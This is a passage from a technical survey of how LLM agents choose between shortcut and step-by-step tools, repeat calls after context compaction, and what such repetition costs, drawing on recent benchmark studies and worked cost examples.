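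A shortcut's procedure has to fit the state, or $p$ will be high. How often agents use a sequence of tools is only a rough guide to whether it will fit. Li and colleagues found that most common sequences did not work as fixed pipelines, because the agent still had to fill in arguments, choose between results or deal with failures. A good error report at least keeps $L$ small. When one of Li and colleagues' shortcuts fails, it returns the results so far and the reason for stopping, so the agent can continue with atomic tools. *Adaptive Skill Granularity for Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar system, which switches to small tools when a large one fails observably. Neither safeguard helps if the shortcut reads the wrong file without reporting an error.

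The agent must also be able to do without the intermediate results. It didn't need the times for the rejected cafés, but it may need to see a newly written script, because it might want to correct the script before running it. It may also need a value later that the shortcut did not return, and have to fetch it.

Finally, the agent should have done little of the shortcut's work already. `local_exploration` is well suited to the start of a task, when $d = 0$, but later it would reread both files to provide a detail from one of them. How much work a shortcut saves depends on the steps the agent has actually completed, but the agent can account only for the steps it knows about. If records of earlier steps are lost, it can overestimate the savings.

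## Why an agent that has lost its place may choose the shortcut too often

To continue a job with atomic tools, an agent has to know which step comes next. A shortcut that runs the whole procedure from the beginning doesn't require this. An agent that forgets its earlier steps may therefore choose the shortcut more often, even when most of the steps it runs are already done.

Suppose an agent has to prepare a monthly sales summary. It can download the figures, remove duplicates, add up the sales for each region, draw a chart, write a table and export everything as a PDF, or it can call a shortcut tool, `make_summary`, that does all six steps at once. After the agent has added up the regional sales, compaction removes the record of its progress. It can still call `make_summary`, which needs only the month given in the user's instruction, but to draw the chart it must know that the regional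 totals exist and where it saved them.

In *CIPO*, Li and colleagues designed shortcuts for which the agent supplies the arguments of the first atomic tool, while later tools take theirs from earlier outputs where possible. An agent that has forgotten a file's path can still call a shortcut that starts by listing the directory, but it can't call `read_file`.

The argument is strongest when the agent keeps forgetting. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), researchers removed the agent's own messages and all the results it had fetched during customer-service tasks. The agents repeated their lookups until they ran out of steps and solved none of the tasks. Such an agent may never get from the first atomic step to the second, whereas a tool that runs the whole sequence in one call doesn't require it to remember anything between steps.

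### An illustrative example

In this example with invented numbers, each of the six steps costs 1 with atomic tools. The shortcut always redoes the whole job and costs 4. It needs one model call and six operations, so this would be its cost if a model call cost 0.4 and a tool operation 0.6. The agent can also check how far it has got, which costs 1.5. When it has to choose, it has completed between zero and five steps, with each number equally likely.

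An agent that remembers its progress takes the shortcut only if the remaining steps would cost more than 4. If the costs are equal, it uses atomic tools.

| Steps completed | Cost of the remaining steps | Choice of an agent that remembers | Its cost | Extra cost of always taking the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Shortcut | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | Shortcut | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | Atomic tools | 4 | 0 |
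| 3 | 3 | Atomic tools | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | Atomic tools | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | Atomic tools | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 3.5 | | 3.0 | 1.0 |

An agent that knows it has forgotten its progress has two sensible options. It can take the shortcut immediately, for 4.0, or check its progress first and then choose correctly, for 1.5 + 3.0 = 4.5 on average. Because 4.0 is lower, the agent takes the shortcut in all six states, while an agent that remembers takes it in two. Without a shortcut, the forgetful agent would have to check and then finish the remaining steps, for 1.5 + 3.5 = 5.0 on average.

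| | With the shortcut | Without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The agent remembers | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| The agent has forgotten, and checking costs 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| The agent has forgotten, and checking costs 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The shortcut saves an average of 0.5 for an agent that remembers its earlier steps, and 1.0 for one that has forgotten them, if checking takes a lot of work. Forgetting therefore makes the shortcut more useful, and the agent uses it more often. This choice is reasonable given what the agent knows, but it still wastes some effort, because in the last three states the agent could have finished with less work by using atomic tools. A better memory would save 1.0 on average, but advising the agent to use the shortcut less would only make things worse.

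### When the agent should check first

If checking costs only 0.5, the agent pays 3.5 on average by checking first, and always taking the shortcut becomes a mistake. More generally, let $S$ be the cost of the shortcut, $R$ the unknown cost of the remaining steps and $c$ the cost of checking. Taking the shortcut without checking is cheaper only if

$$c > \mathbb{E}\big[\max(S - R,\ 0)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the average effort the agent wastes by always taking the shortcut. In the example this is 1.0, so the agent should check whenever checking takes less effort than one atomic step.

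An agent can often easily check which steps it has completed. If it edits code or writes documents, it can list a folder and see which files exist. Checking is harder when the completed steps leave few traces, for example if the agent has read and compared twenty web pages without saving any notes.

Even a vague record helps. Suppose a summary records only that the agent has completed at least three steps. The remaining steps then take 2 units of effort on average, so checking first takes 3.5 in total even if the check itself takes the higher value of 1.5, and the agent should no longer take the shortcut without checking.

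An agent that doesn't realise it has forgotten anything is worse off than one that does. It believes it is at the beginning, where the shortcut costs 4 and the atomic steps cost 6, so it has no reason to check its progress, however low the cost of checking.

Models also differ in how readily they look things up. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) counted how often agents consulted records of earlier work in 7,040 tasks where such records were available. GPT-5.4 made 0.14 calls to the records per task and GPT-5.5 made 6.41, although the two models made similar numbers of calls to the current environment. The records came from earlier experience, not necessarily from the same episode, so the figures don't measure how often an agent checks its place. But they suggest that some models might take the shortcut without checking because they rarely look things up.

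The example applies only if repeating finished steps does no harm beyond the extra work. If one of those steps had sent an email or charged a customer, running the shortcut would repeat that action, so a careful agent that had lost its place should avoid the shortcut. The example also depends on the shortcut working. If it fails partway, the agent may still have to find its place among the atomic steps.

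An agent may also return to a shortcut because it has forgotten that the shortcut failed. In the system from *Adaptive Skill Granularity for Coding Agents*, a program outside the model makes and logs the switch to small tools after a large one fails, so compacting the model's context would not necessarily undo the switch. But if an agent makes this decision from its visible context and a summary leaves out the failure, the agent may call the same large tool again. This is an inference from how the system works, as the paper did not test compaction.

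### Experiments on memory and tool choice

A direct test would give agents both atomic and shortcut tools, vary how much of their history they keep, and count how often they choose each kind of tool. No experiment found so far does all three, so the claim that forgetting makes agents overuse shortcuts is an inference. Chen and colleagues did test the claim that forgetting makes agents repeat calls, by deleting the record of a single call.

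The study closest to this question is *Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its agents worked on a desktop computer. At each step, they chose between an ordinary action, such as a click, and a tool that could replace several ordinary actions, such as one that sets a spreadsheet cell's value. The 309 tasks came from a benchmark introduced in *OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025). MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to tools.

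Fan and colleagues varied how many screenshots the agent could see. An agent running on the reasoning model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking solved 34.5% of the tasks with the latest four screenshots and 30.6% with the latest two. In two further conditions, the harness also replaced the screenshot after every successful tool call with a short text marker. But in every condition the agent kept a one-line description of each earlier step, so it could still see where it was in the task. The researchers also report the number of tasks with tool calls only for the condition with four ordinary screenshots. The experiment therefore shows that removing images can reduce success, but not whether it changes the choice of tool.

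Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraCUA*, trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model to keep notes on completed steps and values it would need later, and another copy on the same data without the notes. Both could use clicks and high-level tools. The copy with notes solved 27.0% of the tasks in an average of 8.46 steps, and the copy without notes solved 25.4% in 8.56 steps.

The researchers did not compare how often the two copies used high-level tools. We can't infer this from the average number of steps, because shortcuts would shorten an episode and repeated actions would lengthen it, so the average might hardly change if forgetting led to both. The copies also differed so little in success that the notes may have barely affected what the agent remembered.

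A third experiment added to the history instead of removing part of it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models 500 questions that the models could answer without a tool. For example, a model with a current-weather tool had to say which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. The researchers asked each question once at the start of a conversation and once after the model had used the tool to answer a different question, such as one about the weather in Paris.

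All six models called the tool less often on the second occasion. The share of questions with an unneeded call fell from 76.0% to 53.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 16.0% to 2.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. For the other four models it fell by less than four percentage points. Those smaller drops could be chance, since each model saw each question only once per condition.

So a longer visible history can make unneeded tool calls rarer, which is consistent with the argument. But the earlier exchange contained no information about progress on the new question, and it may simply have shown the model what the tool was for. The experiment also included only one tool, so it did not test how a model chooses between large and small ones.

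Adding a shortcut to Chen and colleagues' deletion test could answer the question directly. Researchers would stop an agent at many points in a job, delete the record of its completed steps, and count how often it then chose the shortcut. If the argument is right, deletion should increase shortcut use most when the agent has nearly finished, because an agent that remembers should rarely take the shortcut there. If deletion instead increased shortcut use by the same amount at every point, the agent would probably just be reacting to having less text.

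If long contexts discourage tool use in general, compaction could encourage it just by shortening the context. Jia and colleagues normally showed agents only the tools for the current application. When they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the descriptions of all 158 tools, the share of suitable tasks that it solved with a tool fell from 20.4% to 12.4%. They think the long descriptions made the model less inclined to use tools. A fair test of compaction would therefore compare deleting the record of the job with deleting an equally long but irrelevant passage.

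### Tool overuse without forgetting

Agents also call tools they don't need when nothing is missing from their context. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, define the tool overuse rate as

$$\mathcal{O} = \alpha \cdot \beta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of questions that a model can answer correctly without tools, and $\beta$ is the share of those questions on which it calls a tool anyway. If a model can answer 80% of the questions unaided and calls a tool on half of these, the rate is 40%.

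In tests on GSM8K, a collection of school-level mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B unnecessarily called tools on more than 30% of the questions, and Llama's rate was above 50%. The researchers then gave two agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, 50 questions that needed no tools and told them to use tools only when necessary. XAgent made 44 tool calls, 35 of them to the file system, and in one case saved a result for no reason. AgentGPT made 16 calls to a tool for writing code, at least one of them after it had produced the answer. Both systems took about ten times as long as the underlying model alone.

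In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on the same collection. Each model first tried every question eight times without tools. The researchers called a question simple for a model if the model got it right at least half the time, and complex otherwise. They then let each model decide whether to use tools.

| Models | Tool calls per simple question | Tool calls per complex question | Simple questions correct, no tools | Simple questions correct, tools available |
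|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large models accessed online | 0.53 | 0.58 | 93.2% | 86.4% |
| Four models trained to use tools by reinforcement learning | 1.42 | 1.57 | 93.2% | 89.9% |
| Six general open models | 0.86 | 0.93 | 95.8% | 81.3% |

The models used tools almost as often on simple questions as on complex ones, although they needed them much less on the simple ones. Making tools available also lowered accuracy on the simple questions. Part of that fall is probably a selection effect. The researchers apparently used the same no-tools attempts both to pick the simple questions and to score them, so lucky answers inflate the no-tools scores. But luck can't explain the largest falls, such as Llama-3.2-3B's from 88.6% to 39.4%.

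Zeng and colleagues give two reasons for the overuse. The first is that models misjudge which questions they can answer without tools. The researchers measured how reliably models could solve each question by having them answer it 1,024 times without tools. Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 tool calls on questions it nearly always answered correctly on its own, but it often made none on the hardest questions. When the researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to prefer correct solutions with few tool calls over correct solutions with many, it used tools 82.8% less and became slightly more accurate.

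The second reason is the reward in training. If a model is rewarded only for the right answer, an unnecessary call doesn't lower its reward. In one training run, the number of turns with tool calls rose by 65%. A reward that also accounted for efficiency cut these turns by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, while accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers changed the training, not what the model could remember, so forgetting can't have been the main cause of these extra calls.

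In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the model. They built 18 test environments with easy, medium and hard tasks, which required arithmetic, factual knowledge, or following a procedure without losing track. Most models could solve the easy tasks without a tool, but Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 of them.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's hidden states before it had written anything, whether the model would need a tool. They measured its accuracy by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needs a tool than to one that doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5, and the classifier reached between 0.89 and 0.96 on the six models tested. It also scored at least 0.83 among tasks of the same difficulty level, which suggests it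 had learned more than how to tell easy tasks from hard ones.

This seems to contradict Zeng and colleagues, who concluded that models misjudge their own knowledge. But they inferred this from the models' behaviour, and a model can contain information about whether it needs a tool without using it to choose an action. Sun and colleagues had the classifier supply the first sentence of the model's reply, which stated whether a tool was necessary. This reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%, so the information was good enough to improve the choice.

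All three studies compare using a tool with answering directly, so they don't show that agents prefer large tools to small ones. *UltraCUA* is more relevant to that question. After its first stage of training, the agent often failed on tasks where it had called a high-level tool. Reinforcement learning reduced these failures from 122 to 66, and the agent used high-level tools less overall, even though the reward included a bonus for solving a task with a tool. Yang and colleagues conclude that many of the earlier calls had been harmful. That may be too strong. The overall success rate rose only from 27.0% to 28.9%, so many of the tasks would probably have failed without the tool too.

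An agent may choose unnecessary tools before it has forgotten anything. A study of forgetting would first have to measure how often this happens when the agent has its full history, then check whether it happens more often when part of that history is missing.

### Agents that neglect high-level tools

Other evidence suggests that agents use high-level tools too rarely. Jia and colleagues gave computer-use agents 158 tools for common desktop programs and let them choose at each step between a tool and an ordinary action. Installing an extension for a code editor, for example, takes at least four steps by mouse and keyboard but one with a tool. Human reviewers judged that tools would speed up the work in 250 of the 361 tasks.

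The researchers report that even the best single model, Claude 4 Sonnet, had a "tool invocation rate" of only 36.3%. Fan and colleagues cite this as the share of tasks on which strong models call a tool, but the measure is different. It is

$$\mathrm{TIR} = \frac{n_t + n_g}{N_t + N_g},$$

where $N_t$ is the number of tasks in which tools would help, and $n_t$ the number of these that the agent solved with a tool. $N_g$ is the number of tasks in which tools would not help, and $n_g$ the number that it solved without one. Every failed task lowers the rate, whichever tools the agent used.

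Claude solved 43.3% of all tasks when it could take up to 50 steps, so the gap between 36.3% and 100% is mostly tasks it failed. It succeeded after making what the reviewers considered the wrong choice about tools in only 7.0% of tasks. Where tools would help, it solved 42.4% of tasks overall and 35.3% with a tool, which means it used a tool in 83% of its successes on those tasks. For the other systems tested with the same step limit, this share was between 62% and 86%. These results don't show that agents widely neglected tools, at least in the tasks they solved. The rate doesn't measure how often they called tools in the tasks they failed.

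Fan and colleagues offer better evidence because they counted tool use directly. A suitable tool was available in 230 of their 309 tasks. The reasoning model called a tool in 55 of those 230 tasks (23.9%), and a version without explicit reasoning did so in 13.9%. For the media player VLC, suitable tools existed for 16 of 17 tasks, but neither model called one.

Using the tools more often would not necessarily have helped. Adding tools raised the reasoning model's success rate by 4.0 percentage points but lowered the other model's by 5.9. In the word processor, the reasoning model solved 42% of the tasks in which it called a tool and 82% of the others. Fan and colleagues think this gap arose partly because the model used tools on harder tasks and partly because it passed wrong arguments to them.

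They also trained the reasoning model with a bonus for tool calls. The share of spreadsheet tasks in which it used a tool rose from 3% to 33%, but it did not solve more of the tasks held back for testing. Many of its calls ran without an error but achieved nothing. For example, none of 23 calls to a find-and-replace tool that used search patterns did what the task required, and the tool reported success even when it had replaced nothing. It therefore makes some sense for a model to avoid a tool it can't use properly.

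More capable agents don't always use high-level tools more. In *UltraCUA*, the strongest system made the most tool calls and used the widest variety of tools. But in *RecreationWorld* (2026), where agents could use both the graphical interface and the command line, the highest-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, also relied most on the interface. It used 49.5% of its calls to look at the screen and 23.4% to click or type. A command counts as one call even if it contains many operations, so these percentages understate how much work the model did through commands. Still, the result suggests that checking the screen often can be part of a good strategy.

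Underuse changes the starting point for the argument about forgetting. In the six-step example, an agent that remembered its progress used the shortcut exactly when it should, but real agents may not. Suppose the agent always ignored `make_summary` while it remembered its progress, at an average cost of 3.5. If forgetting then made it use the shortcut every time, its cost would rise to 4.0. If it kept ignoring the shortcut, it would have to check its progress first, and its cost would rise to 5.0. An increase in shortcut use after compaction may therefore be the lowest-cost response to a lost record. To tell whether it is overuse, researchers need to know how much of the job the agent had already finished and what it would have cost to find out.

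## What repeated calls cost and how they affect task success

The price of a model call depends largely on how much text the harness sends with it, so a repeated call can cost several times as much late in an episode as near the beginning. The examples so far use the same price for every call and leave out this difference. A repeated call can also put the task at risk if the agent has few steps or little time left.

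### The bill for an episode

Providers charge different prices for three kinds of tokens. New input is text the model has not processed before, such as the latest tool result. Cached input is text at the start of the prompt that is unchanged from the previous prompt. The provider can reuse stored computations for it and typically charges between a tenth and a fifth of the normal input price. Output is the text the model writes, including its tool calls, and costs the most per token.

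Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, adds up these charges over the $T$ turns of an episode. Suppose the prompt at turn $t$ contains $n_t$ tokens, of which $k_t$ are cached, and the model writes $g_t$ tokens. With a further term for running the tools, the bill is

$$\text{Cost} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,p_{\text{cache}}\,k_t + p_{\text{in}}\,(n_t - k_t) + p_{\text{out}}\,g_t + e_t\,\big].$$

The three values of $p$ are prices per token. The term $e_t$, which Kumar leaves out, is the cost of running the tool. Reading a file costs almost nothing, but a paid search or a long test run on a rented machine may cost more than the model call.

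As long as the harness only adds to the history, nearly the whole prompt is cached. Kumar simulated an ideal cache for 600 published coding-agent runs from two harnesses and two open models, and 98.6% of the input tokens were cached. Charging the full price for every input token would have overestimated the cost about sevenfold. Real caches expire and sometimes miss, so the error is smaller in practice. If the cache worked only half as well, the overestimate would be about 1.45-fold.

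In the earlier example, an agent added 1,000 tokens per step and had processed about 1.2 million tokens of history after 50 steps. The open model Kimi K2.6 costs $0.95 per million tokens of new input, $0.16 for cached input and $4.00 for output. At these prices, processing that history would cost about $1.16 without a cache and $0.23 with one.

Cached input can still be the largest cost because the harness sends it so often. *CliffCompaction* reports that, without compaction, an agent running on the model GLM 5.1 cost an average of $0.55 per task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in a Linux terminal. Cached input accounted for 78% of that cost.

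Not running repeated calls saves little when the tools use few resources, because the agent still writes each call and reads the result. In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues had the harness refuse repeated calls and return the earlier result. The agent used about 24,900 tokens per task, compared with 23,900 when the harness ran every call.

### Why the same call costs more late in an episode

Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens to make an unnecessary call, receives a 300-token result and has 30 more turns to go. The table shows what 1,000 such calls would cost at Kimi K2.6's prices, excluding tool execution.

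| Part of the bill | With 10,000 tokens of context | With 100,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the existing context once more | $1.60 | $16.00 |
| Writing the call | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Reading the result for the first time | $0.29 | $0.29 |
| Carrying the call and its result through the later turns | $2.35 | $2.35 |
| Total | $5.04 | $19.44 |

The same call costs almost four times as much with the longer context. An unnecessary call near the start of an episode costs little by itself, but its text stays in the context for more turns, which adds to the cost.

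Kumar's 600 runs show how strongly the number of turns affects the bill. It explained 84% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, while the average size of a tool result explained 4%. The fitted relationship was roughly

$$\text{Cost} \propto T^{1.23},$$

so a run with twice as many turns cost about 2.3 times as much. Between the shortest tenth of the runs and the longest, the median number of turns rose from 36 to 168 and the median cost rose sevenfold, although the typical tool result was smaller in the longer runs.

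Some of this relationship is inevitable because the cost is a sum over turns. Kumar did not test whether agents could have skipped any turns and still solved their tasks. The collection leaves out runs that reached their turn limit, which probably include many of the worst cases of repetition.

### How a step limit turns waste into failure

When an agent has a step limit, wasted calls are more likely to make it fail on tasks that require more steps. Chen and colleagues allowed 30 turns per task in CodeGym. Suppose a task requires 20 useful calls, each call takes one turn, and the agent makes one repeated call for every two useful ones. It would finish on the last turn, and any further repeat would make it fail. At the same rate of repetition, it would finish a task that requires ten useful calls in 15 turns.

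In the AppWorld experiments, a single compaction usually added only a few steps, but a few extra steps can push an agent over its limit if it is already close.

*Stop Going in Circles* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs on Jev, a fast model that picks the next action from a list without writing out any reasoning. In one household task, the agent had to cool a tomato and put it in the microwave, but it put the tomato in without cooling it. It then kept opening, examining and closing the microwave until it reached the 100-step limit. In another run of the same task, the harness detected the repetition at step 27 and let a larger language model choose two actions. The larger model took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task at step 34.

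### More re-reading at a lower cost

Compaction shortens each prompt, but the agent may have to read files again. *CliffCompaction* measured both effects on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. With the full history in view, an agent running on Kimi K2.7 made 10.90 re-reads per task and cost $0.24. The paper then limited the context to about 16,000 tokens and compared four ways of shortening it.

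Their own method drops long tool results and keeps short ones. It shortens older tool calls and the agent's older thoughts without rewording them, and it leaves the most recent turns unchanged. At each compaction, it discards whatever remained from the previous one, so it never compacts the same text twice.

| Method | Additional re-reads per task | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
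| Drop the oldest turns | 3.80 | $0.26 | 72.80% |
| Write a summary | 2.35 | $0.18 | 70.27% |
| Clear old tool results, then summarise if necessary | 4.68 | $0.20 | 71.00% |
| The researchers' method | 5.04 | $0.19 | 71.33% |

The agent re-read most under the researchers' method, yet each task cost 21% less than with the full history because every call after a compaction has a shorter prompt. At the K2.6 prices above, cutting the context from 100,000 tokens to 10,000 saves 1.4 cents on each later call, which would pay for almost three more calls at the shorter length. The first call after a compaction is an exception, because the provider has to process the changed text again at the full input price.

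That exception explains why dropping the oldest turns cost more than keeping everything. Once the context is full, this method changes the beginning of the prompt at nearly every step, so the cache is of little use. The agent made fewer additional re-reads than under the researchers' method, but the bill was about a third higher.

### When re-reading is useful

Re-reading a file can also improve the agent's work. *CliffCompaction* argues that when a tool result is dropped, the visible gap prompts the agent to reopen the file if it needs the exact text. A summary instead puts a plausible description in place of the contents, and the agent may rely on it even if it omits something important. Summarization was also the only one of the four methods under which the agent opened fewer new files than with the full history (0.68 fewer per task).

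The success rates are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. For Kimi K2.7, summaries and the researchers' method differed by only about one percentage point, which could be chance. In KernelBench, agents rewrite programs for graphics chips to make them faster. With the researchers' method, the agent made 102.7 re-reads per problem, and its programs were 3.58 times as fast as the originals. With summaries, it made 91.8 re-reads per problem, and its programs were 3.47 times as fast, at a similar cost. But the two methods also differ in how much text they keep and how accurate it is, so the gaps may not explain the difference in results.

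Kumar's data offer some independent support. The harnesses truncated 518 of the 56,164 tool results for length and marked each cut. In 468 cases, the marker included instructions for recovering the missing text, such as searching for something more specific. The agent's next action was a narrower request in 76.9% of these cases, compared with 44.0% of the 50 cases without instructions. No agent repeated the identical command. The agents clearly reacted to the missing text, but Kumar did not check whether they found it.

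The amount of re-reading also varies greatly between sessions. All nine coding sessions that Saha examined included at least one compaction, but four contained no re-reads. In the worst session, the agent fetched about 31,600 tokens again, a sixth of its context window.

Across the nine sessions, 24 of the 61 re-reads fetched content from before a compaction, about 78,000 tokens in total. At assumed prices of $3 per million tokens for new input and $0.30 for cached input, loading this text again would cost 23 cents, and keeping it in context for another 50 turns would cost $1.17. The nine sessions cost about $52 in total, so this re-reading was probably a small part of the bill, even counting the calls themselves.

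### Cost per solved task

A low cost per task is no advantage if the agent solves too few tasks. Dividing the average cost of an attempt by the share of tasks solved is one way to account for both. The table gives the results for Kimi K2.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the costs and success rates from *CliffCompaction*.

| Context limit | Method | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
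|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | No compaction | 59.16% | $0.40 | $0.68 |
| 32,000 tokens | Summaries | 58.36% | $0.24 | $0.41 |
| 32,000 tokens | The researchers' method | 61.42% | $0.24 | $0.39 |
| 16,000 tokens | Summaries | 55.45% | $0.26 | $0.47 |
| 16,000 tokens | The researchers' method | 61.42% | $0.19 | $0.31 |
| 8,000 tokens | Summaries | 42.97% | $0.60 | $1.40 |
| 8,000 tokens | The researchers' method | 50.00% | $0.25 | $0.50 |

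With the researchers' method at 16,000 tokens, a solved task cost less than half as much as with the full context. Most of this gain came from the lower bill, since the difference in success rate was small enough to be chance. With summaries at 8,000 tokens, a solved task cost about twice as much as with the full context, because the agent failed more often and the harness generated many more summaries. The researchers did not count repeated work in this experiment, so it is unclear how much it added to the cost.

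These costs assume a perfect cache. For the researchers' method, the provider's actual charges matched them at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens but were higher at 32,000, where an attempt cost $0.30 instead of $0.24.

Cost per solved task also doesn't show the cost of solving one more task. With the researchers' method at 16,000 tokens, the agent solved 61.42% of tasks per attempt. If every attempt had that same chance of success, whatever the task, three attempts would solve about 94% of tasks at least once. The actual figure was 74.2%, because some tasks were too hard for the agent no matter how often it tried.

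Together with the SWE-bench results, these figures show that the number of calls is a poor measure of cost. An agent can read more files and cost less, or cost more because its harness keeps rewriting the history. Whether a repeated call is expensive depends on how long the context is and whether the cache still works.

### Looping runs fail more often

In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues compared runs with at least one looping action to runs without any. All of these agents worked with summaries.

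| Model | Failed, with looping | Failed, without looping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 61.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 51.3% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 41.4% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.6% | 11.7% |

Looping runs failed more often for every model. With Qwen3-8B, they also contained 10.5 more actions and about 11,000 more tokens than the others.

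This doesn't show that the loops caused the failures, because hard tasks can cause both. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent loops on 20% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones. It fails 10% of the easy tasks and 80% of the hard ones, whether or not it loops. Looping runs would then fail 66% of the time and other runs 24%, because most of the looping runs are on hard tasks.

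Two details suggest that difficulty matters in the real data too. Qwen3-8B's looping runs contained 6.5 looping actions on average, so about four of their 10.5 additional actions had other causes. Also, with the full history, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high for tasks with a looping action as for tasks without one, but 2.00 times as high for tasks with a repeated call that returned new information. Gaining information is unlikely to have done more harm than gaining none, so both kinds of repeat are probably more common when the agent is struggling.

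A better test is to reduce looping and see whether success improves. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid looping actions, which lowered its loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1%. Its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, but should have risen by almost nine percentage points if loops had caused the whole difference in failure between its looping and loop-free runs. On the 164 tasks that the trained agent typically answered within four steps, it solved 30.1%, the same share as before training, in 2.7 steps instead of 13.0. For this small model, most of the avoided steps were wasted, but removing them barely improved success.

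Larger models gained more from the same kind of training, which raised success from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B. The gain for Qwen3-14B is about what one would expect if loops had caused the whole difference. But the training also changed other habits, such as how soon the agent submitted an answer, so some of the gain may have come from those changes. A plausible reason larger models gained more is that a weak model fails for lack of ability whether or not it loops, while a stronger one can use the steps it saves.

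### Some repeating runs succeed

Yu and colleagues used a stricter measure, counting a repeat only when the agent took the same action for at least the third time in what appeared to be the same state. Jev could see its full history throughout. The table covers the household tasks in ALFWorld, a navigation game called MapReader and a cooking game.

| Environment | Solved, with repeats | Solved, without repeats |
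|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 14 of 44 | 90 of 90 |
| MapReader | 3 of 64 | 36 of 36 |
| Cooking | 7 of 51 | 47 of 49 |

In total, 24 of the 159 runs with repeats succeeded. Repetition is therefore a strong warning sign of failure in these environments, but stopping every run that repeated a call would also have stopped some that were going to succeed.

The near-perfect record of the other runs is partly a result of how the experiment works, because failure can cause repetition as well as result from it. An agent that solves the task early has little time to repeat itself. An agent still wandering through the same few rooms after 80 steps has almost no new actions left to try, so it will probably repeat itself whatever the original problem was.

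Yu and colleagues also prevented most repeats by making Jev choose a different action. In MapReader, this reduced the number of repeated steps from 5,462 to about 40 and raised the success rate from 39% to 62%. Repetition had evidently kept the agent from solving some tasks. But even with almost no repeats left, the agent still failed 38% of the tasks, so escaping a loop was often not enough for it to succeed.

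### Longer runs that succeed more often

More steps can also go together with better results. In *T1*, Yang and colleagues' starting model solved 49.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and took 31.5 turns on average. After reinforcement learning, it solved 64.0% and took 94.4 turns, so judging efficiency by turns alone would make the better agent look three times as wasteful.

Some of those turns presumably went into testing solutions and fixing mistakes that the earlier model had missed. Results on KernelBench show the benefit of additional steps more directly. With the compaction method from *CliffCompaction*, Kimi K2.7's programs were 2.23 times as fast as the originals after 200 steps and 3.58 times as fast after 400. Without compaction, most runs filled the context window after about 100 steps, and the programs were on average only 1.30 times as fast.

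But the averages in *T1* don't show how many of the additional turns were useful. Before the supervised training that produced the starting model, the base model averaged 41.1 turns and solved only 43.8% of the tasks, so longer runs didn't mean better results at that stage. In another of the project's training runs, faulty summaries also lengthened episodes by making agents repeat finished work. Average turns divided by the success rate rose from about 64 turns per solved task before reinforcement learning to about 148 afterwards.

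Success also rose unevenly, from 58% to 78% on medium-difficulty tasks but only from 30% to 33% on hard ones. On six unsolved tasks that Yang and colleagues examined, the trained agent took between 164 and 473 turns before running out of time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took between 6 and 40, though it could read longer prompts and reason before acting. Only four of the trained agent's failures across the benchmark reached the 500-turn limit, so a higher limit would have helped little with the others.

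## Ways to reduce repeated calls and misused shortcuts

An agent may make an unnecessary call because the record of its earlier work is missing, because it has the record but uses it poorly, or because it picks a tool that does too much or too little for the task. These problems need different fixes. A better summary can restore a lost file path, but it won't help an agent that ignores the summary or doesn't know when a shortcut tool is worth using.

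### Keeping recent calls and summarising older ones

The easiest fix for a missing record is to choose more carefully what the harness keeps. In *Less Context, Better Agents*, Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues (2026) tested this on a bookkeeping task. A GPT-5 agent had to enter the items from 50 hotel bills into Microsoft's accounting software, and a bill counted as complete only if the amount left over was exactly zero. After every call, the software returned a long description of the form on the screen. A second model, GPT-4.1, played the user and answered the agent's questions. The researchers ran all 50 bills five times with each kind of context.

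| Visible context | Bills completed | Tokens for 50 bills | Time for 50 bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 71.0% | 1.48 million | 14.6 hours |
| Latest five calls and their results | 79.0% | 0.54 million | 5.4 hours |
| Latest five calls, and a short summary | 91.6% | 0.55 million | 5.8 hours |

The full history did worst because it contained many outdated descriptions of the form, and the agent acted on these in 34 of its 73 failures. When the agent saw only the latest five calls, it did this in 6 of 53 failures, but it stopped too early in 18 runs instead of 9, apparently because it had lost track of how much of the bill remained. Adding the summary reduced these early stops to 3.

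Failures in which the agent entered an item twice or wrongly skipped one, such as the second of two charges called "Hotel Tax", fell from 12 with the full history to 11 with the latest five calls and 5 with the summary. This combined category is the study's closest measure of repeated calls, which it did not count.

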